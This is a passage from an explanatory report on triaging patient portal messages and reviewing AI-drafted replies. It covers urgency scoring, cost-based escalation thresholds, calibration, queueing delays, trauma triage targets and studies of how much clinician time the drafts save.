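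Triage is even harder to check in languages other than English, because there is so little data. Of 341,836 patients who messaged their primary care doctors at Mass General Brigham, a Boston system, 97.1% preferred English and 1.1% Spanish, according to *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*. Suppose a team there labelled 20,000 random messages to train a classifier. About 220 would come from patients who prefer Spanish, if they write as often as everyone else. If 2% of those were urgent, the classifier would have four or five examples to learn from, and some of them would be in English. A test set drawn the same way would have too few urgent messages from these patients to show whether the classifier misses them. Guo and colleagues raise the concern that automated triage could push messages from underserved patients down the queue, and a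 clinic that reports only one overall sensitivity wouldn't notice if this happened.

Another way to build a score is to compare messages in pairs. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, trained models to pick the more urgent of two portal messages, then used the results to sort an inbox. Their small trained models scored 15 or 16 points higher on sorting than untrained models of the same size. Ranking helps a nurse who will read every message decide where to start. But it doesn't determine which messages need a person now, because the top message may be harmless on a quiet day and even the tenth may be an emergency on a bad one.

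### Answering only when the AI is confident

A clinic can also escalate when the AI's assessment is uncertain. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of this, at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic that uses an AI from the company K Health. The patient answers about 25 questions in five minutes, and the AI uses the answers and the health record to estimate the probability that the patient needs an emergency department. If the probability is clearly low or clearly high, the physician can see the AI's suggested diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. If it falls in between, the AI only suggests considering an emergency referral. Every patient then has a video visit with a physician.

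The AI withheld its advice in 133 of 639 cases with complete records (21%). Physician graders rated the advice it gave as potentially harmful in 2.8% of the 461 visits studied, compared with 4.6% for the treating physicians' decisions. They rated 77% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67% of the physicians' decisions.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the confidence gate works. The researchers didn't grade the 133 withheld cases, so nobody knows whether the advice in them was worse. K Health also paid for the study, and its employees helped grade the advice, knowing which came from the AI.

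The gate is also narrow, because it checks only how confident the AI is about whether the patient needs emergency care. An AI can be confident that a sore throat is not an emergency and still suggest an antibiotic to which the patient is allergic. Some bad advice passed the gate, including a case in which the AI overlooked a history of heart failure in a patient who coughed at night and was short of breath when lying down. The physicians sometimes did better because patients told them something on video that contradicted the questionnaire. A clinician checking a draft reply doesn't get that second account unless somebody calls the patient.

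### Emergency advice from chatbots and symptom checkers

Consumer chatbots make the same decision without a clinician reviewing their answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases and tested each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care. They had ChatGPT Health choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. In clear emergencies, 52% of its answers told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

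That headline figure comes from only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 wrong answers. In another test, covering stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the chatbot underrated the emergency in none of 128 answers, so the figure does not mean that the service misses half of all emergencies. The failures came in cases where the danger depended on how the illness was developing. In one asthma answer, the chatbot noted rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing ventilation, then pointed out that the patient was still speaking in full sentences.

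Reassurance from family or friends could also change the advice. In borderline cases, 13% of answers shifted to another level of urgency when a comment from them played down the symptoms, compared with 3% without one. Most of the shifted answers stayed within what physicians considered acceptable. But patients' messages often contain such remarks, and Ruth played down her own symptoms by blaming the toothpaste.

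Smaller tests give mixed results. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized all five simulated emergencies, while the NHS 111 online checker underrated the urgency of one, though five cases are too few to rank the tools. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* tested a tool for surgical patients, which correctly handled 12 of 14 questions about life-threatening problems. It missed a hot, swollen, painful leg, which may mean a blood clot, and a sudden loss of feeling in an arm.

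*AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 22 AI triage studies, none of which used real patient data from routine general practice. Nineteen came from hospitals or emergency departments. British general practice ought to be the best place to study such triage, because practices in England received 8.3 million online requests in October 2025, about three times as many as in October 2023.

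A later search for prospective studies in primary care in any country found four, from Finland, Canada, the United States and the Netherlands (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*). All four tested fixed rules or decision trees, and none checked whether accuracy differed by patient group. The safety figures also depend on how each study defined "safe". The Finnish tool was rated 97.6% safe even though it underrated the urgency of 17.2% of cases, because the definition allowed advice less urgent than the nurse's if it still seemed safe. Its sensitivity was 62.6%. The Canadian tool caught every emergency, but there were only ten. So there is still no good evidence on how often AI triage of online requests to British practices misses an urgent case.

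### Urgent messages and risky drafts

All these methods estimate how badly the patient needs a person. A review queue also has to account for how much harm the draft could do, and a message can rank high on one measure and low on the other.

Daniel, another invented patient, is 71 and takes warfarin, a blood thinner. He writes: "My knee aches after gardening. What can I take for it? No rush." The AI drafts a friendly reply recommending ibuprofen three times a day with food. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding.

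A topic sorter files Daniel's message as a routine medication question. No hard stop fires, and the urgency score is correctly low because his only complaint is a sore knee. The AI's confidence may well be high too, since ibuprofen is a common answer to the question. The danger arises only when the AI drafts a reply suggesting ibuprofen. A reply suggesting acetaminophen would carry much less risk.

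Suppose Daniel's message is one of four in the queue, and the staff have time for only two in the next hour. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| Message | Draft | Urgency | Draft risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure in the chest since breakfast | Call 911 now | 95 | 10 |
| Ruth: refill, puffy lips | Refill promised, change toothpaste | 90 | 95 |
| Daniel: sore knee, no rush | Take ibuprofen | 5 | 90 |
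| Where to park | Directions to the garage | 2 | 5 |

If the clinic sorts by urgency, staff deal with Ruth and the patient with chest pressure. Daniel's draft waits among the routine ones, where a reviewer used to easy messages is likely to approve it quickly. If the clinic sorts by draft risk, staff deal with Ruth and Daniel. The patient with chest pressure waits because the draft is correct, even though it can't help until somebody sends it. Averaging the urgency and risk scores would give the chest message 52.5 and Daniel's 47.5, so with a threshold of 60 both would stay in the ordinary queue.

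The clinic should keep the urgency and draft risk scores separate and act if either is high. Urgency should determine how soon a person sees the message, and software can estimate it when the message arrives. Draft risk should determine how carefully someone checks the reply, and estimating it requires the finished draft and the patient's record.

Scores for draft risk are at an early stage. Stanford's error checker is one attempt, and even its better version correctly named only 58% of the errors. In the meantime, clinics can apply hard stops to drafts as well as to messages. For example, a rule could hold any draft that recommends a drug until someone has checked it against the patient's medications, allergies and conditions. This would delay many harmless replies, but it would stop Daniel's even if nobody suspected that a question about a sore knee was dangerous.

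## Setting the threshold

A model might give Ruth's message a 3% chance of needing a person, since most of it is about a refill. Whether 3% is high enough to escalate depends on how much worse it is to miss an urgent message than to escalate a harmless one. A clinic can't work out that difference from its message data alone.

### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that a message needs a person, *M* the cost of a missed escalation and *N* the cost of a needless one. If the clinic leaves the message in the ordinary queue, its expected cost is *p* × *M*. If it escalates, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *N*. Escalating is the cheaper choice when

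(1 − *p*) × *N* < *p* × *M*

which rearranges to

*p* > *N* / (*N* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the threshold, which depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a needless escalation. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, and Ruth's message stays in the queue. If a miss is 49 times as bad, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%, and somebody phones her.

The threshold can be calculated from harm to patients instead of money. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) take the example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They estimate that 95 in 100 patients die or suffer severe harm if a cancer is missed, 15 in 100 if it is detected, and 5 in 100 if they have unnecessary surgery. Detection therefore prevents 80 of the 95 bad outcomes, and the threshold for surgery is 5 / (5 + 80), or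 about 6%. For messages too, *M* should include only the harm that escalation would have prevented.

A threshold chosen without weighing the harm of each type of error can be much too high or too low. In the same data, the threshold that gave the fewest wrong classifications was 31%, because counting errors treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. At 31%, the model missed 12% of cancers, compared with 2% at the threshold that weighed those harms.

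Using a single value of *M* is also a simplification, since a day's delay matters much more for swollen lips than for a mild rash. A clinic can set a lower threshold for more dangerous topics. A hard stop is in effect a threshold of zero for one named condition.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages a day, 20 of them urgent, and is choosing between a higher threshold (setting A) and a lower one (setting B) for the same model.

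| Per day | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 80% |
| Urgent messages escalated | 16 | 19 |
| Urgent messages missed | 4 | 1 |
| Needless escalations | 49 | 196 |
| All escalations | 65 | 215 |
| Clinician time at 4 minutes each | 4.3 hours | 14.3 hours |

B catches three more urgent messages than A but makes 147 more needless escalations, or 49 for each extra catch. B is therefore better only if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a needless escalation. This matches the formula, which gives a threshold of 2% at that ratio, because 3 of the 150 extra messages that B escalates (2%) are urgent.

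The clinic should judge B by the extra 150 messages it escalates. About 9% of all the messages B escalates are urgent, well above a 2% threshold, but A would have escalated most of those urgent messages too.

The four-minute review time is an assumption, and measured times vary a lot. At four minutes per review, B takes ten more clinician hours a day than A, or 3 hours and 20 minutes for each additional urgent message. If those hours come from other patients' care, *N* should include the resulting harm.

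### Calibration

The rule requires a calibrated model, meaning that about 2% of the messages it scores at 2% turn out to be urgent, about 10% of those it scores at 10%, and so on. A model can rank messages well without being calibrated. Halving every score from a calibrated model would keep the messages in the same order, but a message with a true probability of 3% would score 1.5% and fall below a 2% threshold.

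To check calibration, clinicians label a random sample of ordinary messages without seeing the scores. The clinic then groups the messages by score and compares each group's average score with the share that clinicians called urgent. The groups near the threshold matter most, because errors there change which messages are escalated, but they also need the most labelling. With perfect calibration, 500 messages scored at 2% would include 10 urgent ones on average, but could easily include anywhere from 4 to 17.

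Statisticians often summarize calibration with the slope and intercept of a line that predicts the outcome from the model's score, with both on the log-odds scale. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 are ideal. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. If the slope is near 1, a negative intercept means the scores are generally too high.

Training on an unusual mix of messages can make a model poorly calibrated. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, describe a tool that finds messages from patients in crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and domestic violence, at Cerebral, an American online mental health service. Crisis messages were so rare that the team added more of them to its labelled messages, until they made up 32%. In use, they made up about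 0.5% of all messages and 5.4% of those that passed a keyword filter and reached the model.

The slope in use was 0.96, close to the ideal of 1, but the intercept was −1.43. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that a message scored at 4.8% had only about a 1% chance of being a crisis. To escalate at a true probability of 4.8%, Cerebral would have needed a score threshold of about 17%. Scores that are too high cause extra false alarms, which the team preferred to misses. If a model's scores were too low, it would miss crises, and a clinic might not notice for a long time.

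Calibration also depends on what "urgent" means. Gatto and colleagues know of no accepted standard for medical urgency outside emergency medicine, so they worked with clinicians to define six levels, ranging from emergency attention to no medical attention. A clinic using such a scale has to decide which levels need a person. If the clinic later changes that decision, every probability changes too, and it has to check the calibration again.

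### Comparing settings by net benefit

Few clinics can say exactly how bad a missed case is. Wynants and colleagues suggest finding a sensible range instead, by asking people the largest number of false alarms they would tolerate to find one true case. Comparing net benefit across that range then shows whether the preferred setting changes.

Net benefit counts the urgent messages caught and subtracts a penalty for needless escalations. At a threshold *t*, the penalty for each needless escalation is *t* / (1 − *t*) of a caught urgent message. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5% threshold, which implies that leaving a disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily. At that threshold, each needless escalation would subtract 1/19 of the credit for catching an urgent message.

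For the invented clinic, the net benefit per 1,000 messages is as follows.

| Cost of a miss, in needless escalations | Threshold | Setting A | Setting B | Escalate everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 13.6 | 9.2 | −29.0 |
| 49 | 2% | 15.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| 99 | 1% | 15.5 | 17.0 | 10.1 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 16.0 | 18.8 | 19.0 |

Setting B's score of 17.0 means that, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless escalation, B is worth as much as a filter that catches 17 urgent messages and raises no false alarms. Escalating nothing always scores zero. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* counts a classifier as clinically useful only if it beats both acting on everyone and acting on no one. A and B both pass that test unless a miss is considered extremely harmful. Escalating everything scores higher than B only if a miss is more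 than 784 times as bad as a needless escalation.

If the clinic's staff put the ratio between 20 and 40, they should choose A and don't need to agree on an exact number. If their estimates run from 20 to 100, they can't choose from the table alone and need either a better estimate of the harm or a better model.

Net benefit also helps when other measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer, one of which ranked patients better but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't choose between the models from those two facts alone, but can compare them directly by their net benefit at the thresholds doctors would actually use. However, net benefit treats all misses as equally bad and all needless escalations as equally bad, and in a busy queue some needless escalations are worse than others.

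### What waiting adds

A needless escalation takes four minutes of a clinician's time and also delays every message behind it. Suppose one reviewer handles all escalated messages and can clear *c* an hour, while *a* arrive an hour. The average wait before the reviewer opens a message is

*a* / (*c* × (*c* − *a*)) hours

At four minutes per message, the reviewer clears 15 an hour. If 12 messages arrive an hour, the average wait is 16 minutes, but if 14 arrive, it is 56 minutes. At 14 an hour, reviewing takes 56 minutes of every hour, which leaves four minutes to recover from any burst of messages.

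This is the simplest standard queueing model. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, use it as the starting point for studying software that flags urgent scans for radiologists. The model assumes that messages arrive at random at a steady average rate, that handling times vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution), and that one reviewer works without breaks and takes messages in order of arrival. If every case took exactly four minutes, the waits would be half as long. Monday-morning peaks would make waits longer. The formula gives a long-run average, so a queue that starts empty each morning wouldn't reach 56 minutes within one shift, but one that starts with a night's backlog could begin above that.

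Suppose the clinic's 1,000 messages arrive over ten hours. With one reviewer, setting A escalates 6.5 messages an hour, and the average wait is about 3 minutes. Setting B escalates 21.5 an hour, but one reviewer can clear only 15, so the backlog grows by 6.5 messages every hour. Adding a second reviewer cuts the average wait under B to about 4 minutes. If a clinic switched from A to B without hiring anyone, it would escalate more of the urgent messages, but the reviewer would reach many of them too late.

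A smaller change can also do harm. Suppose the clinic lowers its threshold so that it escalates 140 messages a day instead of 120, which raises arrivals from 12 to 14 an hour. If the added messages are urgent as often as those between A and B, the clinic catches one more urgent message every two or three days. But the roughly 17 urgent messages a day that it was already catching each wait up to 40 minutes longer. That adds up to about 28 hours of extra waiting for each additional urgent message caught, roughly as long as that message might have waited in the ordinary queue. A 40-minute delay could be fatal for a patient whose airway is closing.

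The formula also shows how much one more escalation delays the other messages. The total added wait is about 5 minutes at 6.5 arrivals an hour, 80 minutes at 12 an hour, and about 14 hours at 14 an hour. The harm from a needless escalation, *N*, therefore depends on how busy the queue is. Wynants and colleagues make the same point about specialist care, where false positives do more harm when the waiting list is long because they delay patients who need treatment. By the formula, a clinic should raise its threshold when the queue is busy, but adding a reviewer is usually better because a higher threshold would leave patients who write at those times with less protection.

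### Handling the most urgent messages first

Much of this damage comes from reviewing messages in order of arrival. Suppose the reviewer handles messages that score above setting A's threshold first, and reviews other escalated messages only when none of those are waiting. With 14 escalations an hour, 6.5 score above that threshold and wait about 7 minutes on average, while the other 7.5 wait about 99 minutes. The overall average is still 56 minutes, because changing the order doesn't give the reviewer more time.

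Priority ordering makes a cautious threshold much safer for top-priority messages. When escalations rise from 12 to 14 an hour, these messages wait only one minute longer, compared with 40 minutes longer without priority ordering. If the reviewer also interrupts other work whenever a top-priority message arrives, the wait for these messages falls from 7 minutes to 3, and the others wait about 102 minutes.

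But an urgent message with a middling score now waits longer than it would have in a simple queue. In Thompson and colleagues' model, the average wait for urgent cases is the sensitivity times the wait of flagged cases, plus the share of urgent cases not flagged times the wait of unflagged ones. In the example, urgent messages that reach the reviewer wait roughly 15 minutes on average, but one or two a day wait more than an hour and a half, which a clinic would miss if it reported only the average.

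Priority ordering helps most where staff are busiest. Thompson and colleagues consider software that catches 95% of diseased scans and wrongly flags 11% of the others, with 10% of scans diseased and ten minutes to read each one. Their formulas give a saving of about 3 minutes per diseased scan when a lone radiologist is busy 30% of the time, and about 36 minutes at 80%. (The paper puts the savings at about 2 minutes and about an hour. An hour can't be right under these assumptions, because the average wait without the software would be only 40 minutes.)

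A flag also becomes less useful when too many cases carry it. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) models software that moves scans showing a blocked brain artery to the front of the queue. These patients saved the most time when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of the scans without a blockage. Beyond that, flagged patients increasingly waited behind one another. Patients with bleeding around the brain, a different emergency which the software didn't detect, were delayed by an average of under 15 minutes at the 20% rate and about 50 minutes as false alarms increased. The best rate would differ for messages, where urgent cases are rarer and reviews are shorter, but a clinic that prioritizes chest pain will likewise delay any emergency its software doesn't recognize.

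When the same model included several flags, staff could either treat all flagged cases alike or rank the conditions by how quickly each one does harm. Ranking generally saved more time for the top-ranked condition but delayed the lower-ranked ones more.

The pairwise ranking that Gatto and colleagues tested can also sort messages by how often each one wins its comparisons. Sorting 140 messages takes 9,730 comparisons, though the software can reuse earlier comparisons when a new message arrives. But a win rate isn't a probability, so the clinic can't use it in the cost formula.

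### Two thresholds

A service that lets the AI send some replies without a clinician's approval can use two score thresholds. It sends replies that score below the lower threshold immediately, holds those between the two for review, and escalates those above the upper one. In an ordinary draft queue, the lower threshold is effectively zero because a clinician must approve every reply.

Both thresholds follow from comparing costs, as before. Take a needless escalation as one unit of cost and a miss as 49. Suppose checking a draft takes one minute instead of four, so it costs a quarter of a unit, and reviewers recognize 60% of the messages that need a person. Review is worth its cost when it prevents more harm than that quarter-unit, or

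0.6 × *p* × 49 > 0.25

This gives a lower threshold of about 0.9%. Escalation becomes the better choice when a possible needless escalation costs less than a review plus the harm that reviewers would let through, or

(1 − *p*) < 0.25 + 0.4 × *p* × 49

This gives an upper threshold of about 3.6%. The service would send replies to messages below 0.9%, review those between 0.9% and 3.6%, and escalate the rest. Ruth's message, at 3%, would go to a reviewer, who would have a 60% chance of realizing she needs a call.

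The width of the middle band depends heavily on what share of the messages that need a person reviewers recognize. If they recognize only 30%, the band shrinks to between 1.7% and 2.1%. At 25% it disappears, and the service would do better to send or escalate each message without the intermediate check. A designer who assumes that reviewers catch everything will make the band much too wide and put dangerous cases in it.

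These thresholds apply to single messages, whereas the agreement levels Utah requires of its prescription pilots apply to the system's whole record and determine when review can be relaxed.

### How health services choose in practice

Cerebral is a rare documented case of a health service that set its threshold by first weighing false alarms against missed crises. The team asked six of its clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussion they settled on 20, which gives a threshold of 4.8%. The team did not survey patients. Wynants and colleagues note that patients and physicians tend to value outcomes differently, and that patients' views ultimately matter more.

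The published results list a threshold of 0.01, which would imply that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Neither threshold fits the reported scores. A quarter of the harmless messages that reached the model in use scored 0.069 or more, so either threshold should have flagged at least that many, but the tool flagged only 3%. Presumably, either the tool used a higher threshold or the scores came from another version of the model.

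Whatever the threshold was, the tool caught 97.5% of known crises, and about two-thirds of its flags were right. The true sensitivity may be lower, because the team learned of a missed crisis only if somebody else passed it on to the specialists. The daily median time from message to triage was 8 to 13 minutes, compared with an average of more than 9 hours previously. Most of the remaining delay occurred because the software checked for new messages only every ten minutes. With only about 25 flags a day, the specialists typically dealt with each one within a minute.

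**By staff capacity.** A clinic can set the threshold according to how many cases its staff can review. One reviewer working eight hours at four minutes per case can handle 120 cases, so the clinic escalates the 120 cases with the highest scores. This keeps the workload predictable, but it makes the value of *M* depend on the rota. If 30 more urgent messages than usual arrive during a flu outbreak, other urgent messages fall below the threshold.

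Hospitals often consider both staff capacity and accuracy when setting a threshold. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme, PREDICT, that shows clinicians the number of alerts, the sensitivity and the share of correct alerts at several thresholds. The clinicians then pick one that performs well enough and that they can staff. This is sensible, and they can at least see what share of cases each threshold would miss. But they don't state how much worse they consider a missed case than a false alarm, so a later team can't tell whether the threshold reflected the danger to patients or a shortage of nurses.

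**The threshold can follow a round number or a statistical rule.** PREDICT's options include a limit of two or three alerts for every true case. In the invented clinic, A makes about four escalations per urgent message and B about eleven. A limit of three would require a stricter threshold than A's and would probably miss more than four emergencies a day.

Another of PREDICT's options is Youden's index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. A and B tie at 175 points each. The index gives a point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity, so with 980 harmless messages and 20 urgent ones, a miss counts as much as 49 needless escalations. If 10% of messages were urgent, a miss would count as much as only 9, although it would be just as dangerous for the patient. Choosing the threshold with the most correct classifications is worse still,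 because the best policy would then be to escalate nothing, which is right for 98% of messages.

Health systems that use AI for portal messages seldom publish this kind of reasoning. Neither Emory nor Kaiser Permanente's Southern California group, for example, gives a cost ratio or a target for missed emergencies to explain its settings, so outsiders can't tell whether they were chosen for caution or convenience.

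### Targets from trauma care

Ambulance crews must decide which injured patients need a specialized trauma centre and which can go to an ordinary hospital, and trauma care has had public targets for these decisions for years. According to *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022), American trauma systems aim to miss no more than 5% of seriously injured patients (under-triage) and to send no more than 35% of patients with lesser injuries to trauma centres (over-triage). They accept more over-triage because under-triage is associated with more deaths. The guideline divides its criteria into red for high risk and yellow for moderate risk, and recommends a destination for each.

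Setting B would meet both targets, with 5% under-triage and 20% over-triage, but A would miss the under-triage target. The over-triage limit doesn't transfer well to messages, however. In the invented clinic, needlessly escalating 35% of harmless messages would mean 343 a day, or nearly 23 hours of clinician time, because harmless messages greatly outnumber urgent ones. B's 196 needless escalations are 20% of harmless messages but 91% of all the messages it escalates, so a clinic that publishes an over-triage rate has to state which denominator it uses.

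Trauma systems mostly miss the under-triage target. A review cited by Newgard and colleagues found under-triage of 14% to 34% and over-triage of 12% to 31%. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* reports that the Dutch limit for under-triage is 10%, and that no trauma system covering all hospitals meets either country's limit while keeping over-triage acceptable. Under-triage also depends on how well crews follow the rules. At a Swiss hospital described in *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, under-triage was 20%, but correct use of the existing criteria would have cut it to 4.6%.

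An overall rate can also hide which patients are missed most often. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that no trauma team was waiting for 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients in 2023. The rate of such under-triage was 29.7% for women and 21.7% for men. Of the 38 under-triaged patients who died, 36 were over 64. Nearly all had been hurt in minor falls, which look routine in older people, much as Ruth's message does.

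The targets rest partly on judgement. Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022) compared triage tools for England in *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* and described the best balance between sensitivity and specificity as unknown. A later English study, *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, identified four good tools and concluded that the choice among them depends on how common major trauma is and how one values missed cases and false alarms. A messaging clinic needs the same inputs to set its threshold.

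Clinics can directly copy trauma centres' practice of measuring both mistakes. *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), the standards the American College of Surgeons uses to verify trauma centres, lists over- and under-triage rates among the things every centre must audit, though that list sets no numerical limit. The college released a new edition in October 2026, which takes effect a year later.

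Regular audits matter because improvements may not last. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, followed 281,268 injured patients in one large trauma system. Under-triage fell by 15.2% as soon as new guidelines took effect, then rose by 2.4% a year for the next five years.

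## How much clinician time review takes

Health systems introduced draft replies largely to reduce the time clinicians spend on messages. A draft can shorten the writing, but the reviewer has to read it, and checking it against the patient's record takes even longer. Most workload studies, which timed clinicians' ordinary practice rather than careful checking, have found little or no net time saving.

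### Early trials, 2023 and 2024

The first trials are dated because they tested drafts from older models such as GPT-4, but they remain useful because they split a clinician's time into reading and writing. Reading time runs from opening the message to starting a reply, and writing time runs from then until the clinician sends the reply.

In the summer of 2023, Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians at UC San Diego to get the AI drafting tool either immediately (25 physicians) or three weeks later (27). Another 70 physicians worked without it. Across 10,679 replies, the researchers found that the tool raised reading time by 21.8% and made replies 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but the plausible range was from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 20% reduction in time, so it could easily have missed a small one.

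The changes were small when measured in seconds. Median reading time for the physicians who started at once rose from 26 seconds to 31. Two drafts printed in the paper have 103 and 160 words and would take about 25 and 40 seconds to read at a typical 240 words a minute, so five extra seconds is too little to read either one. Many physicians presumably skimmed or ignored the drafts, though some may have read them after clicking "Start with Draft", when the software counted the time as writing.

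A Stanford trial in the same summer found no time saving, but clinicians felt less burdened. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, studied 162 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians for five weeks before they had the tool and five weeks with it. On average, they used 20% of the drafts available to them. Replies took 12 seconds longer, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 73 who completed surveys before and after, average task load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4.

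It is hard to credit the drafts with all of that, because the average clinician used fewer than nine of them in five weeks. The trial had no control group, and fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys, so those who liked the tool may be overrepresented. Reading a draft may still make a reply easier to start, even for a clinician who then writes it from scratch.

Clinicians' own impressions are a poor measure of time. Stanford's primary care pharmacists used 44% of their drafts and agreed more strongly than any other primary care group that the tool saved time, but their logged replies took 54 seconds longer on average. With only eight pharmacists, the increase may be noise, but the logs don't show the savings they perceived. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* describes a similar gap in clinical documentation. Health professionals who used generative AI thought it saved them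 about 26 minutes a day, but their documentation burden did not differ significantly from that of comparable non-users.

The clearest picture of where the time goes comes from a Dutch academic hospital in Groningen. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties for 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but in more than half of those they then deleted nearly all of it. The table gives median times in seconds. (Medians of the parts don't add up to the median of the total.)

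| How the clinician replied | Replies | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Started from the draft, kept under 10% | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| Started from the draft, kept 10% or more | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 |

When clinicians kept the draft's text, they spent 14 seconds less writing and 19 seconds more reading. Their total time was 4 seconds shorter, which is indistinguishable from no change. When they started from a draft but discarded most of it, they took 14 seconds longer than with a blank page, so bad drafts that look promising enough to try add to clinicians' time.

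The replies that kept the draft's text were also longer, at 54 words compared with 34 for those written from scratch, so clinicians produced more text in the same time. The team didn't ask patients about the replies, so it's unclear whether they benefited from the extra length.

Guo and colleagues reviewed 35 studies published between 2023 and 2025 on AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

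### Drafts for messages that need no reply

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* used a New York health system's logs to follow 75 health professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. Changes to the prompt raised their use of drafts from 12% to 20%. Drafts cut turnaround time by 6.76%, although clinicians took slightly more steps in the inbox. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the reduction at about 20 seconds per message, which implies a baseline of about five minutes. "Turnaround" therefore probably means the time spent handling a message, not how long a patient waits for an answer.

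The software drafted a reply to every message, however, and 80% of the messages got no written reply. Some were presumably thank-you notes. Others may have needed a phone call instead of a written reply, as Ruth's does.

Glancing at unneeded drafts can take clinicians as much time as the drafts save. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, each with a draft, and clinicians reply to 200. If drafts save 20 seconds on every reply, the total saving is 67 minutes. Glancing at the other 800 drafts for five seconds each also takes 67 minutes. If drafts save time only on the 39 or so replies that use them, the total saving is 13 minutes, and glancing at each unneeded draft for one second is enough to cancel it.

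The New York researchers suggest generating drafts only for messages likely to benefit from them, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. A clinic could use its topic sorter to skip messages that only say thank you. Alternatively, clinicians could request a draft with a button, but at San Diego's drafting speed they would wait nearly a minute, and many would have finished a short reply by then.

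### Having the tool and using a draft

*AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) reports the largest study so far, which analysed 983,154 first replies that 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York sent between March 2023 and May 2025. The center introduced Epic's drafting tool across its clinics in December 2024. After that, turnaround was 8.6% longer overall, but 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft.

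Both results can be true because the 8.6% covers replies in general after clinicians got the tool, while the 29.5% covers only the replies for which they chose to use a draft. They probably chose drafts mostly for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway.

A hypothetical clinic shows how misleading this can be. It gets 100 messages, 20 easy and 80 hard. Its drafts save no writing time, and looking at them adds ten seconds to every message. Clinicians use the drafts for the easy messages and write the other replies themselves.

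| Average time per reply | 20 easy messages | 80 hard messages | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 60 seconds | 180 seconds | 156 seconds |
| With the tool | 70 seconds | 190 seconds | 166 seconds |

In this clinic, replies took 70 seconds with a draft and 190 without one, so a researcher comparing the two groups could report that drafts make replies 63% faster. But comparing all replies before and after the clinic adopted the tool shows that it made them 6% slower. Only the second comparison measures the tool's effect in this clinic.

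Selection may explain Columbia's result. This is an inference, but other evidence fits it. In the Stanford data described earlier, the error checker found fewer than half as many errors in drafts that clinicians used as in drafts they left alone. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of staff at nine Colorado clinics, where users chose 12% of 21,323 drafts. Of the 12 nurses who answered, 11 said they could reply faster with the tool, compared with 20 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians. The Colorado team suggests that physicians may get more complex messages, which are harder for the AI to answer.

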